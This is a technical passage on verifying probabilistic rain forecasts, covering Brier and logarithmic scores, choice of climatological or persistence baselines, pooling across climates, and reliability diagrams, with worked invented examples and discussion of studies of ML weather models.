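Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026), in *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model*, used the fair Brier score to test whether better training data improve rain forecasts. They retrained AIFS-CRPS, ECMWF's machine-learning ensemble model, with IMERG satellite rain in place of rain from ERA5, and called the new model Laxmi. They kept the same architecture and type of training loss.

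The loss was a nearly fair version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over all rainfall thresholds. Fairness matters because training used only four ensemble members at a time, and with so few members the plain score would encourage serious overconfidence.

The test used 94 forecasts from 2024, each with 50 members, and compared 24-hour rain with IMERG between 60°S and 60°N. One day ahead, Laxmi had a CRPS 19.3% lower than AIFS-CRPS and 20.1% lower than IFS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For rain above the 95th percentile, its BSS was 57.2% higher than that of AIFS-CRPS and 54.4% higher than that of IFS. Laxmi scored better than both on these measures throughout the 15-day forecast.

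A percentage change in a skill score is easy to misread. A 57% rise could be from 0.30 to 0.47, which cuts the Brier score by about a quarter, or from 0.10 to 0.16, which cuts it by only 6%.

Laxmi also produced more realistic rainfall amounts. It produced more than 50 mm in a day 68% as often as IMERG, compared with about 30% for each of the other two models. Its ensemble spread was 0.83 times the size that would match its errors, compared with 0.50 for AIFS-CRPS and 0.66 for IFS. Some of the gain in BSS may therefore come from better calibration, which the other models could get from postprocessing. Schmitt and colleagues do not split the scores into reliability and resolution, so we don't know how much of the gain this explains.

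Testing against IMERG also helped Laxmi, because it was trained on IMERG and could learn any errors that IMERG repeats from year to year. A test against radar and gauges would show how much of its lead is real. The results are good evidence that the training data matter, but they are for daily rain on a 0.25° grid and provide little evidence about skill for a single hour.

Schmitt and colleagues also scored forecasts of total rain from ten storms that reached India. For 150 mm, Laxmi had the best Brier score in seven storms, IFS in two and AIFS-CRPS in one. For 250 mm, Laxmi and IFS each had the best score in five, so Laxmi did not keep its lead from lower amounts. Ten storms are too few to settle which is better for such extreme totals.

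### Very small probabilities and the logarithmic score

The Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecast of 0.001 from one of 0.01. If the true chance is 0.01, a forecast of 0.001 raises the expected penalty by 0.009², or about 0.00008. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that this contradicts our intuition, which compares small probabilities by their ratio, and concludes that the score should not be used to choose between forecasts. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) points out that a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true chance. For example, if the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 0% scores better on average than a forecast of 2.1%.

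The usual alternative is the logarithmic score, also called the ignorance score, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability given to what happened. It is also proper, and lower is better. If the event occurs, a forecast of 0.01 scores 6.6 bits and a forecast of 0.001 scores 10.0. The table shows how the invented forecasts score when only the lowest probability changes. Both skill columns use the constant forecast of 0.05 as the reference.

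| Probability given to the 8,500 driest cases | BSS | Logarithmic skill score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (correct) | 0.358 | 0.41 |
| 0.001 | 0.356 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.356 | minus infinity |

The difference comes from the 85 events in that group. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) prefers the logarithmic score for rare events because of this sensitivity and because the score matches the loss used to train the networks. The paper's other objection, that the Brier score depends on the probabilities of outcomes that did not happen, does not apply to a yes/no event, because the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other.

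The infinite penalty is a serious drawback for ensembles. If the true chance is 5%, ten independent members are all dry 60% of the time, and the event follows in 5% of those cases. About 3% of such hours would therefore have an infinite penalty, and a single one makes the average infinite. Setting a minimum probability avoids this, but the result then depends on the minimum chosen, since lowering it tenfold adds 3.3 bits for every event that no member predicted. This score also gives larger ensembles an advantage. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) found that the score can favour a large climatological ensemble over a smaller one with real skill, and derives a correction for forecasts that follow a bell curve.

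Observation errors are another reason for caution. If the rain record falsely shows an event in 1% of dry hours, a correct forecast of 0.001 will look far too low. This has little effect on the Brier score, but an incorrect forecast that matched the faulty record would get a better logarithmic score than the correct one.

The choice between the scores is partly a choice about whose decisions matter. Consider the penalty that Taggart and Loveday recommend for a user with cutoff $c$, which is $1-c$ for each miss and $c$ for each false alarm. Averaging it over all cutoffs from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives exactly the Brier score, because

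$$2\int_p^1(1-c)\,dc=(1-p)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\int_0^p c\,dc=p^2$$

The Brier score thus gives equal weight to every cutoff. Weighting each cutoff $c$ by $1/[c(1-c)]$ instead gives the logarithmic score, apart from the units. In that score, a cutoff of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as a cutoff of 0.5.

The Brier score's weighting is reasonable for 0.25 mm in an hour, because few people would act on a chance below 1%. For a flood-producing 20 mm, a 1% chance may be enough to act on, so the logarithmic score is a useful addition if the observations are good and the report states any minimum probability. If the user's cutoff is known, the penalty at that cutoff is a more direct measure than either score.

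## Choosing the climatological baseline and pooling different climates

The choice of baseline alone can make a forecast appear skillful. Suppose we sample 5,000 point-hours in each of two regions, and rain exceeds 0.25 mm in 10% of hours in the wet region and 1% in the dry region. A forecaster who knows nothing about the day's weather always states a probability of 0.10 in the wet region and 0.01 in the dry one. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.04995, the average of 0.09 in the wet region and 0.0099 in the dry one. A baseline that states the pooled rate of 5.5% everywhere scores 0.05198, so the forecaster's Brier skill score is 0.039.

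ETS has the same fault. If the forecaster says "yes" at random in 10% of hours in the wet region and 1% in the dry one, they will get about 50 hits in the wet region and half a hit in the dry one. The chance correction treats the 550 "yes" forecasts as if they were spread evenly over both regions, so it deducts only 30.25 hits, which gives an ETS of 0.020.

The forecaster knows only that one region is wetter than the other. The BSS of such a forecast against the pooled rate is the variance of the local base rates divided by $s(1-s)$, which here is 0.045²/0.05198. In Murphy's decomposition, this variance counts as resolution.

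If forecasts in both regions had a BSS of 0.30 against the local climatology, using the pooled baseline would raise it to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.039, or 0.327. The false skill of 0.039 is multiplied by one minus the real skill, so the inflation is largest when the real skill is low.

### Two islands and a real forecast

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined two islands where forecasts have no information beyond the local climate. Daily maximum temperature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +α on one island and −α on the other. The event is a temperature above zero. For 40,000 days, they drew the observations and the forecasts independently from each island's distribution.

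With α = 0, the pooled scores were correctly zero, but they rose as the islands' climates moved apart. At α = 1, the event has a probability of 84% on one island and 16% on the other, which gives a BSS of about 0.46 and an ETS of about 0.30. When α is very large, almost any forecast looks nearly perfect, so it is hard to tell a good system from a mediocre one.

Pooling also gives some places more weight than others. In another experiment, the forecasts had no skill on one island but were good on the other. When the event was about equally rare on both, the island with good forecasts had an ETS of 0.42 and the pooled ETS was 0.19, close to the average of the two islands' scores. Hamill and Juras then made temperatures on the island with good forecasts more variable, so that the event occurred there on 26% of days, compared with 2% on the other. The pooled ETS rose to 0.50, although the average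 of the two scores was only 0.27. Nearly all the hits came from the island with good forecasts, so the forecasts with no skill had little effect on the pooled score.

The effect was large for real precipitation too. Hamill and Juras scored forecasts of more than 5 mm in 24 hours, one to two days ahead, over the contiguous United States in January and February from 1979 to 2003. A single contingency table for the whole country gave an ETS of 0.415. They then sorted the grid points into six groups by how often the event occurred and calculated the ETS for each group. The average, weighted by the number of points in each group, was only about 0.28.

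Not all of the difference is false skill, because averaging gives the dry northwestern Great Plains, where ETS was low, more influence than they had in the single table. The value of 0.28 is a better guide to the score at a typical place, but it is not the "true" skill either, because ETS also depends on the base rate.

A pooled score measures improvement over a reference forecast that uses the same climatology everywhere, even in a desert and a rainforest. One could argue that this makes the score correct, but few users need that comparison. In slides for *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras say that people can calculate scores this way but shouldn't, because the varying climate leads them to false conclusions.

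### What the remedies do to dry regions

One remedy is to choose an event that is equally common everywhere, such as rain above the 95th percentile of the local climate. *QuantWeather* (2026) does this for precipitation forecasts made weeks ahead. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) sets a separate threshold for each place and day of the year.

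Percentile thresholds work poorly for light hourly rain. In the dry region of the example, only 1% of hours exceed 0.25 mm, so the 95th percentile is below that amount and may well be zero. The 99th percentile would be 0.25 mm in the dry region but larger in the wet one, so the scores would no longer measure how well the system forecasts whether it will rain.

Hamill and Juras also suggest two ways to keep the original event. We can give each region its own climatological probability but still add up all the penalties before calculating BSS. Or we can calculate a separate BSS for each region and average them, weighted by the number of cases. Both methods give a score of zero to a forecaster who only repeats the local climatology, but they can disagree about real forecasts. Suppose the BSS is 0.40 in the wet region and −0.20 in the dry one:

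| Method | Overall BSS |
|---|---|
| Pooled baseline of 5.5% | 0.37 |
| Local baselines, penalties added together | 0.34 |
| Average of the two regional scores | 0.10 |

Adding the penalties gives the wet region 90% of the weight, because climatology's penalty there is about nine times as large, so the poor forecasts in the dry region hardly affect the result. Averaging the regional scores gives both regions equal weight but makes the result sensitive to a few bad forecasts. Ten wrong forecasts of 100% lower the BSS by about 0.20 in the dry region and about 0.02 in the wet one.

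The dry region's score can also be very unstable in a short sample. If no rain falls there, a baseline of 1% has a Brier score of 0.0001. A constant forecast of 2% then has a BSS of −3, and one of 0.5% has a BSS of 0.75, although neither contains any information about the day's weather. Hamill and Juras warn that outliers can dominate an average of separate scores. It helps to group places with similar climates and to publish the regional scores next to the average.

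Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker (2008), in *Probabilistic Forecast Calibration Using ECMWF and GFS Ensemble Reforecasts. Part II*, scored 12-hour rain forecasts over the United States by averaging the scores of ten climate groups with equal weight. The uncorrected ensembles did worse than climatology at 5 mm, which Hamill and colleagues attribute partly to the stricter scoring method. Skill also varied between day and night because the models predicted heavy rain too often during the day. Equal weighting magnified this variation, since a small change in bias has a large effect on BSS in dry places.

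Hamill and two colleagues wrote in 2006 that BSS tended to be smaller in drier regions, where climatology was "more skillful". Glahn (2008), in *Reforecasts*, objected that climatology cannot have skill relative to itself. Brier scores are lower in dry regions for both the forecasts and climatology, and Glahn cites earlier work that found only a slight tendency for BSS to be lower there. Glahn is right that a low reference score does not by itself reduce BSS, but an error of a given size reduces BSS more in a dry region, as the ten wrong forecasts show.

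The choice of method can also affect which system scores higher. If we add the penalties, changing the baseline cannot reverse the order of two systems scored on the same cases, because both Brier scores are divided by the same number. If we average regional scores, the order can change, because the baseline determines how much each region's errors count. With either method, Hamill and Juras recommend scoring the climatological forecasts first to check that their skill score is zero.

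### Adding the time of day

The frequency of hourly rain depends on the time of day as well as the place and season. Suppose rain exceeds the threshold 8% of the time during half the day and 2% of the time during the other half. A forecaster who always forecasts those two percentages in their respective halves of the day has a BSS of 0.019 against a constant baseline of 5%. A weather model that reproduced only this daily cycle would get the same score.

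In the September 2026 paper on the GRAF system, Hamill used a climatology that varied by place and month but not by hour. In October, Hamill replaced it with one with separate values for each of the 24 hours, because a monthly average cannot represent the daily cycle of showers and thunderstorms. The retrained network now takes the time of day as an input, so it could have gained skill against the old baseline just by learning the daily cycle.

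Hamill describes the change as "not a large numerical correction" but gives no scores for the same forecasts against both baselines. The invented example also suggests a small effect, especially for heavy rain. If the two rates were 0.8% and 0.2%, the false BSS would be only 0.002.

Even a small effect can matter when comparing versions of a system. Hamill reports that retraining raised BSS from 0.40 to 0.43 at a threshold of 0.25 mm and a lead time of 12 hours. If two scores used different baselines, a missing daily cycle could account for much of a difference this size. Hamill rescored the old version and the new one on the same cases, which is safer than comparing the new score with the one published in September.

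The local, hourly baseline removes false skill but not unequal weighting. Hamill adds the penalties from all grid points before calculating BSS, so the overall score mainly reflects the places and hours where rain is more common.

Dividing the climatology more finely leaves fewer past cases for each estimate, which raises the baseline's expected Brier score, just as a small ensemble raises a forecast's. Five years contain about 150 values for a given month and hour at one grid point. If these were independent, the increase would be only 0.7%, but rain on neighbouring days often comes from the same weather system, so the real increase is larger.

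One way to reduce this noise is to include neighbouring dates. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* uses satellite observations from 2001 to 2019 on dates within seven days of the target date. However, it draws only 50 of these past cases for its climatological ensemble, so the baseline's expected Brier score is about 2% worse than if it used the frequencies from all of them.

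### A climatology from other data

Hamill estimated the hourly climatology from Stage IV analyses for 2020–2024 and verified the forecasts against MRMS in 2025. Using earlier years keeps the baseline independent of the scored cases. But Stage IV and MRMS estimate rainfall differently and on different grids, and 2025 may have been wetter or drier than the earlier years.

If the baseline states a probability $c$ but the event occurs with frequency $s$, the baseline's Brier score is

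$$s(1-s)+(c-s)^2$$

A baseline probability that is too high or too low worsens the baseline's Brier score and so raises the forecast's BSS. In the invented data, where the base rate is 5%, a baseline of 7% would raise BSS from 0.358 to 0.363, and one of 10% to 0.390.

Hamill does not discuss this possible mismatch or report how often each data set exceeds the thresholds, so we don't know how much it affects the published scores. A climatology from earlier years of MRMS would remove the difference between data sets, but not the difference between years. A simpler check is to compare the average climatological probability with the observed frequency in each region, month and hour.

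The climatology must also refer to the same event as the forecast. In Germany, *Radar Maxima* found that hourly rain exceeded 5 mm about once a month at an average gauge. A radar measure of the heaviest rain within 40 km exceeded 5 mm about once every 11 days. Gauge frequencies would therefore be a poor baseline for forecasts of the heaviest rain within 40 km.

### A base rate from the cases being scored

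For the six-hour forecasts, Hamill used the "sample climatological frequency of the verification points" as the baseline, which no forecaster could have known in advance. The paper does not specify whether this is a single rate for all points or a separate rate for each place, month and time of day, and the two choices would affect BSS in opposite directions.

A single rate would bring back the pooling problem and inflate BSS, but separate rates for each place, month and time of day would fit the sample too closely. The test period averages 19 days per month, so each separate rate would be estimated from about 19 cases. If those cases were independent, the baseline's expected Brier score would be about 5% too low, and a BSS that should be 0.30 would be about 0.26.

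This ambiguity makes it unwise to compare these BSS values with those for the hourly forecasts. It does not affect Hamill's finding that the neural network had a better Brier score than a simpler method, because both used the same baseline.

### Harder baselines than climatology

Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, notes general agreement that the baseline should be the most accurate naive forecast available. For short lead times, that may be persistence, which assumes that current conditions will continue. The Glossary of Meteorology's entry for *persistence forecast* describes it as a common standard "especially for very short projections".

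The skill of persistence depends on the correlation ρ between the event in the latest observed hour and the event in the forecast hour. If persistence gives 100% after a wet hour and 0% after a dry one, its BSS against climatology is 2ρ − 1, so it beats climatology only when ρ exceeds 0.5. Murphy points out that combining persistence and climatology is better than using either alone. For a yes/no event, the best combination gives a probability of $s+\rho(1-s)$ after a wet hour and $s(1-\rho)$ after a dry one, and its BSS is ρ². The ETS of persistence is ρ/(2 − ρ).

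| Correlation ρ | BSS of persistence | BSS of the combination | ETS of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | −0.60 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | −0.90 | 0.003 | 0.03 |

With a base rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.6, the combination gives a 62% chance of rain after a wet hour and 2% after a dry one. The invented forecasts, which have a BSS of 0.358 against climatology, would have practically no skill against this baseline. At a correlation of 0.2, their BSS against the combination would be 0.33, only slightly lower than against climatology.

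In the German system in *Radar Maxima*, the latest radar measurement was an important input only for the first few hours of the forecast. Persistence is therefore a demanding baseline for those hours, while climatology is usually harder to beat a day or more ahead. The combination of the two suits both lead times, because it approaches climatology as the correlation with the latest observation fades.

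Mittermaier (2008), in *The Potential Impact of Using Persistence as a Reference Forecast*, tested persistence as a reference for ETS with the British Met Office's forecasts of precipitation, cloud and visibility. Mittermaier found that persistence was a "sterner test" than random forecasts, but that its quality varies, so a model could appear to lose skill during steady weather simply because persistence did better.

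Beyond the first few hours, a smoothed model forecast is often harder to beat than climatology or persistence because it contains information about the coming weather. It is also the right baseline for judging postprocessing. Hamill compared the neural network with smoothed GRAF forecasts because a comparison with climatology alone would have attributed GRAF's own skill to the network. Over the roughest tenth of the terrain, the network's BSS for 5 mm was 25–55% higher than that of the smoothed forecasts, depending on lead time, and the difference was smaller elsewhere.

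A model-based baseline can also have weaknesses unrelated to the question under study. Hamill's baseline for the six-hour network treated the hours as independent and estimated each probability from 50 random draws, while the network calculated its probabilities from a formula. For calibrated probabilities, using 50 draws raises the expected Brier score by 2%, which would lower a BSS of 0.10 by 0.018. At 10 mm in six hours, the network's BSS was only 0.015 to 0.02 higher than the baseline's, so sampling noise may explain much of its advantage. At 0.25 mm and a lead time of 72 hours, the difference was 0.063, too large for the noise to explain. Using many more draws would make the comparison fairer at both thresholds.

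## Whether stated probabilities come true (reliability diagrams)

A reliability diagram plots how often the event occurred against the forecast probability. The Brier skill score combines calibration and resolution in one number, but the diagram shows which probabilities were too high or too low. Drawing one takes five steps:

1. Sort the forecasts into groups with similar probabilities. Scheuerer uses eleven groups: below 5%, 5 to 15%, and so on up to 95% and above.
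2. For each group, calculate the mean forecast probability and the observed frequency of the event.
3. Plot the observed frequency against the mean probability, and join the points.
4. Draw the diagonal, where the two are equal.
5. Add a histogram of the number of forecasts in each group.

Plotting each point at the midpoint of its group, instead of at the group's mean forecast, can be misleading for rare events. NOAA's *Probability Verification* uses ten groups with midpoints of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. With these groups, the 8,500 forecasts of 1% in the invented data would appear at 5% and seem five times too high, although rain followed exactly 1% of them. Scheuerer plots the mean because it can be far from the midpoint, especially in the lowest group and for heavy rain.

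The histogram shows sharpness, which is how often the forecast issues probabilities far from the base rate. It needs a logarithmic scale when most hours are dry. The bar for the 150 forecasts of 0.90 would be less than 2% as tall as the bar for the 8,500 forecasts of 0.01 on a linear scale, but 40% as tall on a logarithmic scale that starts at 10 cases.

### Four common shapes

The points for the invented data lie on the diagonal for forecast probabilities up to 0.30 and below it for higher ones. Rain followed only 55% of the forecasts of 0.60 and 80% of the forecasts of 0.90. The forecasts are overconfident, meaning that their highest probabilities are too close to certainty.

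The table shows what the common faults look like. Its last column gives invented examples of how often rain follows forecasts of 10% and 80% when the base rate is 30%.

| Fault | Position of the curve | Rain after forecasts of 10% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Overforecasting | Below the diagonal throughout | 5% and 65% |
| Underforecasting | Above the diagonal throughout | 20% and 90% |
| Overconfidence | Flatter than the diagonal: above it on the left, below it on the right | 20% and 60% |
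| Underconfidence | Steeper than the diagonal: below it on the left, above it on the right | 4% and 92% |

Overconfidence and overforecasting are hard to tell apart when the event is rare. Suppose the base rate is 5% and each observed frequency is only 80% as far from it as the forecast probability is. Rain then follows 1% of the 0% forecasts and 73% of the 90% forecasts. These forecasts are overconfident, but they are not too high overall, because their mean equals the base rate. The curve still looks like overforecasting because it is at most one percentage point above the diagonal on the left but 17 points below it at 90%.

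Comparing the mean forecast with the base rate therefore helps identify the fault. Writers also use "overforecasting" and "overconfident" differently. *Forecast verification* calls any curve below the diagonal overforecasting, while Hamill calls the simple baseline for six-hour rain overconfident because its curve is below the diagonal over most of the range.

### The base-rate line and the halfway line

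A horizontal line at the base rate $s$ shows where the points would lie if the forecasts had no resolution, meaning that rain was equally frequent whatever the forecast probability.

Another useful line runs halfway between the base-rate line and the diagonal. It follows from Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, in which each group adds to the resolution term and, if it is miscalibrated, to the reliability term. For a group of $n_k$ forecasts with probability $p_k$ and observed frequency $o_k$, the difference between the two, divided by climatology's score, is the group's contribution to BSS:

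$$\frac{n_k}{n}\cdot\frac{(o_k-s)^2-(p_k-o_k)^2}{s(1-s)}=\frac{n_k}{n}\cdot\frac{(p_k-s)(2o_k-p_k-s)}{s(1-s)}$$

The contribution is positive when the observed frequency is closer to the forecast than to the base rate. It is zero on the halfway line $o_k=(p_k+s)/2$, often called the no-skill line. A group adds skill if its point lies above this line to the right of the base rate, or below it to the left.

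| Forecast | Observed | Halfway line | Contribution to BSS | BSS lost to miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.046 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.325 | 0.104 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.475 | 0.174 | 0.003 |

Apart from rounding, the contributions add up to the BSS of 0.358.

*Forecast verification* notes that points between the halfway line and the diagonal contribute positively to the score. Points on the far side of the diagonal do too. Forecasts of 0.60 would add more skill if rain followed 80% of them than if it followed 60%, even though their calibration would be much worse.

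The halfway line also shows why the yes/no forecasts from the invented data have a negative BSS. A "yes" issued as 100% appears at the right-hand edge of the diagram, where the line is at 0.525. Rain followed only 48% of the "yes" forecasts, which puts them below the line, so they lowered the BSS.

A single halfway line uses one base rate for all places and hours. Measured against local climatology, a forecast of 0.10 adds no skill where rain normally falls 10% of the time, even if it is well calibrated. On a pooled diagram, that forecast would still count as skillful because the pooled base rate is only 5%.

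### What a gap costs

The ten-point gap at 0.90 is easy to see on the diagram, but it lowers BSS by only 0.003. The gap at 0.60 lowers it by another 0.001. These effects are small because the Brier score squares the gaps and the two groups contain only 3.5% of the cases.

An almost invisible gap can lower BSS more than a larger gap if it affects most of the forecasts. If the 8,500 forecasts of 0.01 had been 0.03, their point would move by only 2% of the diagram's width, but BSS would fall by 0.007.

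A gap between the forecast probability and the observed frequency matters only to users whose cutoff for buying protection lies between the two. A user who loses €100 in an unprotected event and can buy protection for €85 has a best cutoff of 0.85. Acting on the 150 forecasts of 0.90 costs this user €12,750, while going without protection would have cost €12,000, because the event occurred 120 times. A user with a cutoff of 0.50 would buy protection whether the forecast was 0.90 or 0.80, so the error makes no difference.

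### Calibrated but useless

The diagram for the forecaster who always states 0.05 would have a single point, exactly on the diagonal. The base-rate line and the halfway line also cross the diagonal at that point, so the forecaster's BSS is zero.

Forecasts with similar calibration can also differ greatly in skill. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) examined one-day-ahead forecasts of daily rain in Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016. A postprocessed version of ECMWF's ensemble and a purely statistical forecast had almost the same reliability term, 0.018 and 0.017. But the statistical forecast had a higher resolution term, 0.056 compared with 0.030, so its BSS was about 0.16, while the postprocessed ensemble's was about 0.05.

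Relabelling the probabilities would not remove that difference because, as Zhu and Ebert note, statistical correction cannot improve resolution.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they can with frequency bias. Suppose half of the 350 forecasts of 0.30 were for summer and half were for winter. If rain followed 40% of the summer forecasts and 20% of the winter ones, the combined point would still lie on the diagonal.

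### How far chance can move a point

With few cases, even perfectly calibrated forecasts will not lie exactly on the diagonal. If the 150 forecasts of 0.90 were independent, the standard error of the observed frequency would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times 0.20}{150}}=0.033$$

The gap of 0.10 would then be about three standard errors. But neighbouring points in the same storm tend to be wet or dry together. If the 150 cases contain only as much information as 15 independent ones, the standard error is about 0.10, as large as the gap.

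Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced consistency bars to show how far a point could stray by chance. The method assumes that every forecast probability is correct and simulates what would follow:

1. Draw a new set of forecasts at random from the original ones, allowing repeats.
2. Give each forecast an artificial outcome, so that a forecast of 0.30 has a 30% chance of rain.
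3. Group the forecasts and calculate the "observed" frequencies.
4. Repeat many times, and draw a bar that covers, for example, the middle 90% of the frequencies in each group.

For 150 independent forecasts of 0.90, the bar would run from about 0.86 to 0.94, so the observed 0.80 would be strong evidence of overconfidence. For 15 independent forecasts, it would run from about 0.73 to 1, so 0.80 would be unremarkable. The gap at 0.60 is weak evidence in either case, because the observed 0.55 would lie just inside the bar even with 200 independent forecasts.

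*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) describes these ranges as pointwise, so each applies to only one part of the curve. The chance of a false alarm is higher across the whole diagram. With eleven independent groups and 90% bars, a perfectly calibrated forecast would have at least one point outside its bar 69% of the time.

Confidence intervals surround the observed frequency and show which true frequencies are plausible, whereas consistency bars surround the diagonal and show which observed frequencies a calibrated forecast could produce. Scheuerer and Hamill both use confidence intervals, which they estimate by resampling whole days.

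Resampling whole days matters because the basic method for consistency bars treats the cases as independent. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, show that when successive cases are correlated, even reliable forecasts can lie farther from the diagonal than these bars indicate. They developed a resampling method that preserves this correlation and applied it to wind power forecasts.

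Pinson and colleagues concede that assuming independence may be acceptable for yes/no events, because forecasts of any one probability may be scattered sparsely and randomly over time. This argument is weak for rain on a grid, because they considered only one location at a time, and one storm can produce hundreds of similar forecasts across the grid in the same hour.

### Letting the data set the groups

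The choice of groups can also change the curve. When Dimitriadis and colleagues sorted the 92 postprocessed forecasts for Niamey into 9, 10 or 11 equally wide groups, they got three very different diagrams. Using groups with equal numbers of forecasts does not always solve the problem, because several forecasts can share the value at the boundary between two groups.

Their alternative, called CORP, assumes only that rain does not become less frequent as the forecast probability rises. It starts with a separate group for each distinct probability, ordered from lowest to highest. Whenever a group has a lower observed frequency than the group before it, CORP merges the two and calculates their combined frequency. It repeats this until the frequencies no longer fall from one group to the next. Statisticians call this isotonic regression.

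The table shows the result for six invented forecasts.

| Forecast | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| CORP estimate | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

It rained after the forecast of 0.2 but not after those of 0.3 and 0.5, so CORP merges the three. They form a flat stretch on the reliability diagram, which Dimitriadis and colleagues interpret as a group with a single observed frequency.

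For Niamey, the raw ECMWF ensemble had 52 members. When 9 to 20 of them predicted rain, a forecast probability of 17 to 38%, the CORP estimate of the observed frequency was 12.5%. When 21 to 42 predicted rain, a probability of 40 to 81%, the estimate was 48%. The ensemble's probabilities were therefore too high over much of their range.

For the main invented data set, CORP gives the same five points as before, because the observed frequencies already rise from one group to the next. With millions of cases, fixed groups also give a stable curve, but they can be too coarse for dry hours. Suppose half of the 8,500 lowest forecasts were 0 and half were 0.02, and rain followed 1% of each. Scheuerer's lowest group would combine them into a single point on the diagonal. CORP would show a flat line from 0 to 0.02, because rain was no more frequent after a forecast of 0.02 than after a forecast of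 0.

In simulations, CORP came closer to the true curve than fixed groups did, unless the true curve was nearly flat. In the table, however, its estimate of a 100% chance of rain for forecasts of 0.6 and above is based on only two cases. CORP also fits the curve to the same outcomes used to evaluate the forecasts, so it usually shows some miscalibration even in forecasts that have none.

CORP also does not remove the dependence between neighbouring cases. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that their methods for estimating uncertainty assume that cases are independent, or at least that their order does not matter. A sensible choice for hourly rain is to draw the curve with CORP but estimate its uncertainty by resampling whole days.

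### Choosing a smoothing width

In the hourly study, Hamill used reliability diagrams and Brier scores to choose the neighbourhood width for the smoothed GRAF forecasts. Narrow widths made the probabilities overconfident because one forecast shower can fill most of a small neighbourhood and produce a probability near 100%, even though the shower may well fall elsewhere.

Hamill tried twelve neighbourhood widths, from 3 to 75 grid points, or about 13 to 320 km. Wider neighbourhoods improved calibration but reduced detail. For 0.25 mm at a lead time of 12 hours, a width of 15 grid points gave both the lowest Brier score and the curve closest to the diagonal.

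Hamill chose one width for each range of lead times, using the combined Brier score for thresholds of 0.25, 1, 5 and 10 mm. Brier scores are much larger for light rain because it is more common, so a plain sum would mainly reflect the lower thresholds. The best width for 10 mm alone could be quite different.

Since the widths and the published diagrams both came from 2025 data, the good calibration of the smoothed forecasts is not an independent result. This probably had only a small effect on the diagrams, because Hamill chose just three widths, using a large set of cases.

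The smoothed forecasts and the neural network's forecasts were both generally well calibrated 12 and 48 hours ahead. They differed more clearly in the histograms, where the network issued high probabilities more often at the higher thresholds. If both were well calibrated, the network's higher BSS must have come mainly from better resolution.

Using a neighbourhood does not always reduce resolution. Scheuerer added information from within 60 km to the postprocessing of a German ensemble, and both reliability and resolution improved. Scheuerer suggests that moderate smoothing may have made the forecasts more reliable before the statistical correction, so the correction did not have to pull them as far towards climatology.

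### Heavy six-hour rain two days ahead

Hamill's six-hour forecasts show how sampling error can mislead even with a very large data set. The test covered 228 days in 2025. At thresholds of 0.25 and 2.5 mm, most groups contained millions of point forecasts, and the network's curve stayed within about 2 points of the diagonal at nearly all probabilities. The diagram for 10 mm at a lead time of 48 hours was the hardest to interpret.

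| Forecast at 10 mm, 48 hours ahead | Result |
|---|---|
| 50% | Observed frequency 55% |
| 80% | Observed frequency 88% |
| 90% | About 59,000 forecasts, band from 90 to 96% |
| 100% | 276 forecasts, all followed by the event, band of zero width |

The bands show the 10th to 90th percentiles of the observed frequency when Hamill resampled whole days. The band for the 100% group has no width because all 276 forecasts came true, so every resample that included any of them gave a frequency of 100%. The true frequency could still be below 100%. If the 276 cases were independent, the data would be consistent with a true frequency of 99%. If they came from only three independent storms, a true frequency as low as 37% would have a 5% chance of producing a perfect record.

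Hamill drew a band only if the group appeared in at least half of the resamples. That rule does not exclude a group whose forecasts all came from one day, because any given day appears in about 63% of resamples. Consistency bars would not solve the problem either, because if the forecasts were exactly 100%, every simulated outcome would be rain and the bar would also have zero width.

The 90% group shows how much correlation reduces the information in a sample. With 59,000 independent cases, the band would be about 0.3 points wide. It was about 6 points wide, as it would be with only about 120 independent cases.

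The evidence of underconfidence is stronger in the groups from 40 to 80%. In each, the event occurred about 4 to 8 percentage points more often than forecast, and the band excluded the diagonal. Hamill concludes that the underconfidence is modest but real. The bands cover only 80% of the resamples. Bands covering 95% would be about one and a half times as wide, but most would probably still exclude the diagonal. However, the same wet days could have affected all five groups, so they are not independent confirmations.

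The bands also leave out differences between training runs. Hamill trained five networks for a lead time of 72 hours, differing only in their random seed. One was overconfident at the higher probabilities for heavy rain, although its training and validation losses looked normal. The 48-hour result came from a single network, so the underconfidence could disappear with another seed. Training several networks at 48 hours would show whether it does. Reporting the number of days in each group would make the 276 perfect forecasts easier to interpret.

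## Comparing lead times and testing whether differences are real

Forecasts lose skill as the lead time grows, even if their probabilities stay perfectly calibrated. The table below adds a second group of forecasts to the invented data set. They cover the same 10,000 point-hours but were issued 48 hours ahead instead of 12.

| Forecast probability | Cases | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8,000 | 160 |
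| 0.10 | 1,450 | 145 |
| 0.30 | 450 | 135 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 |

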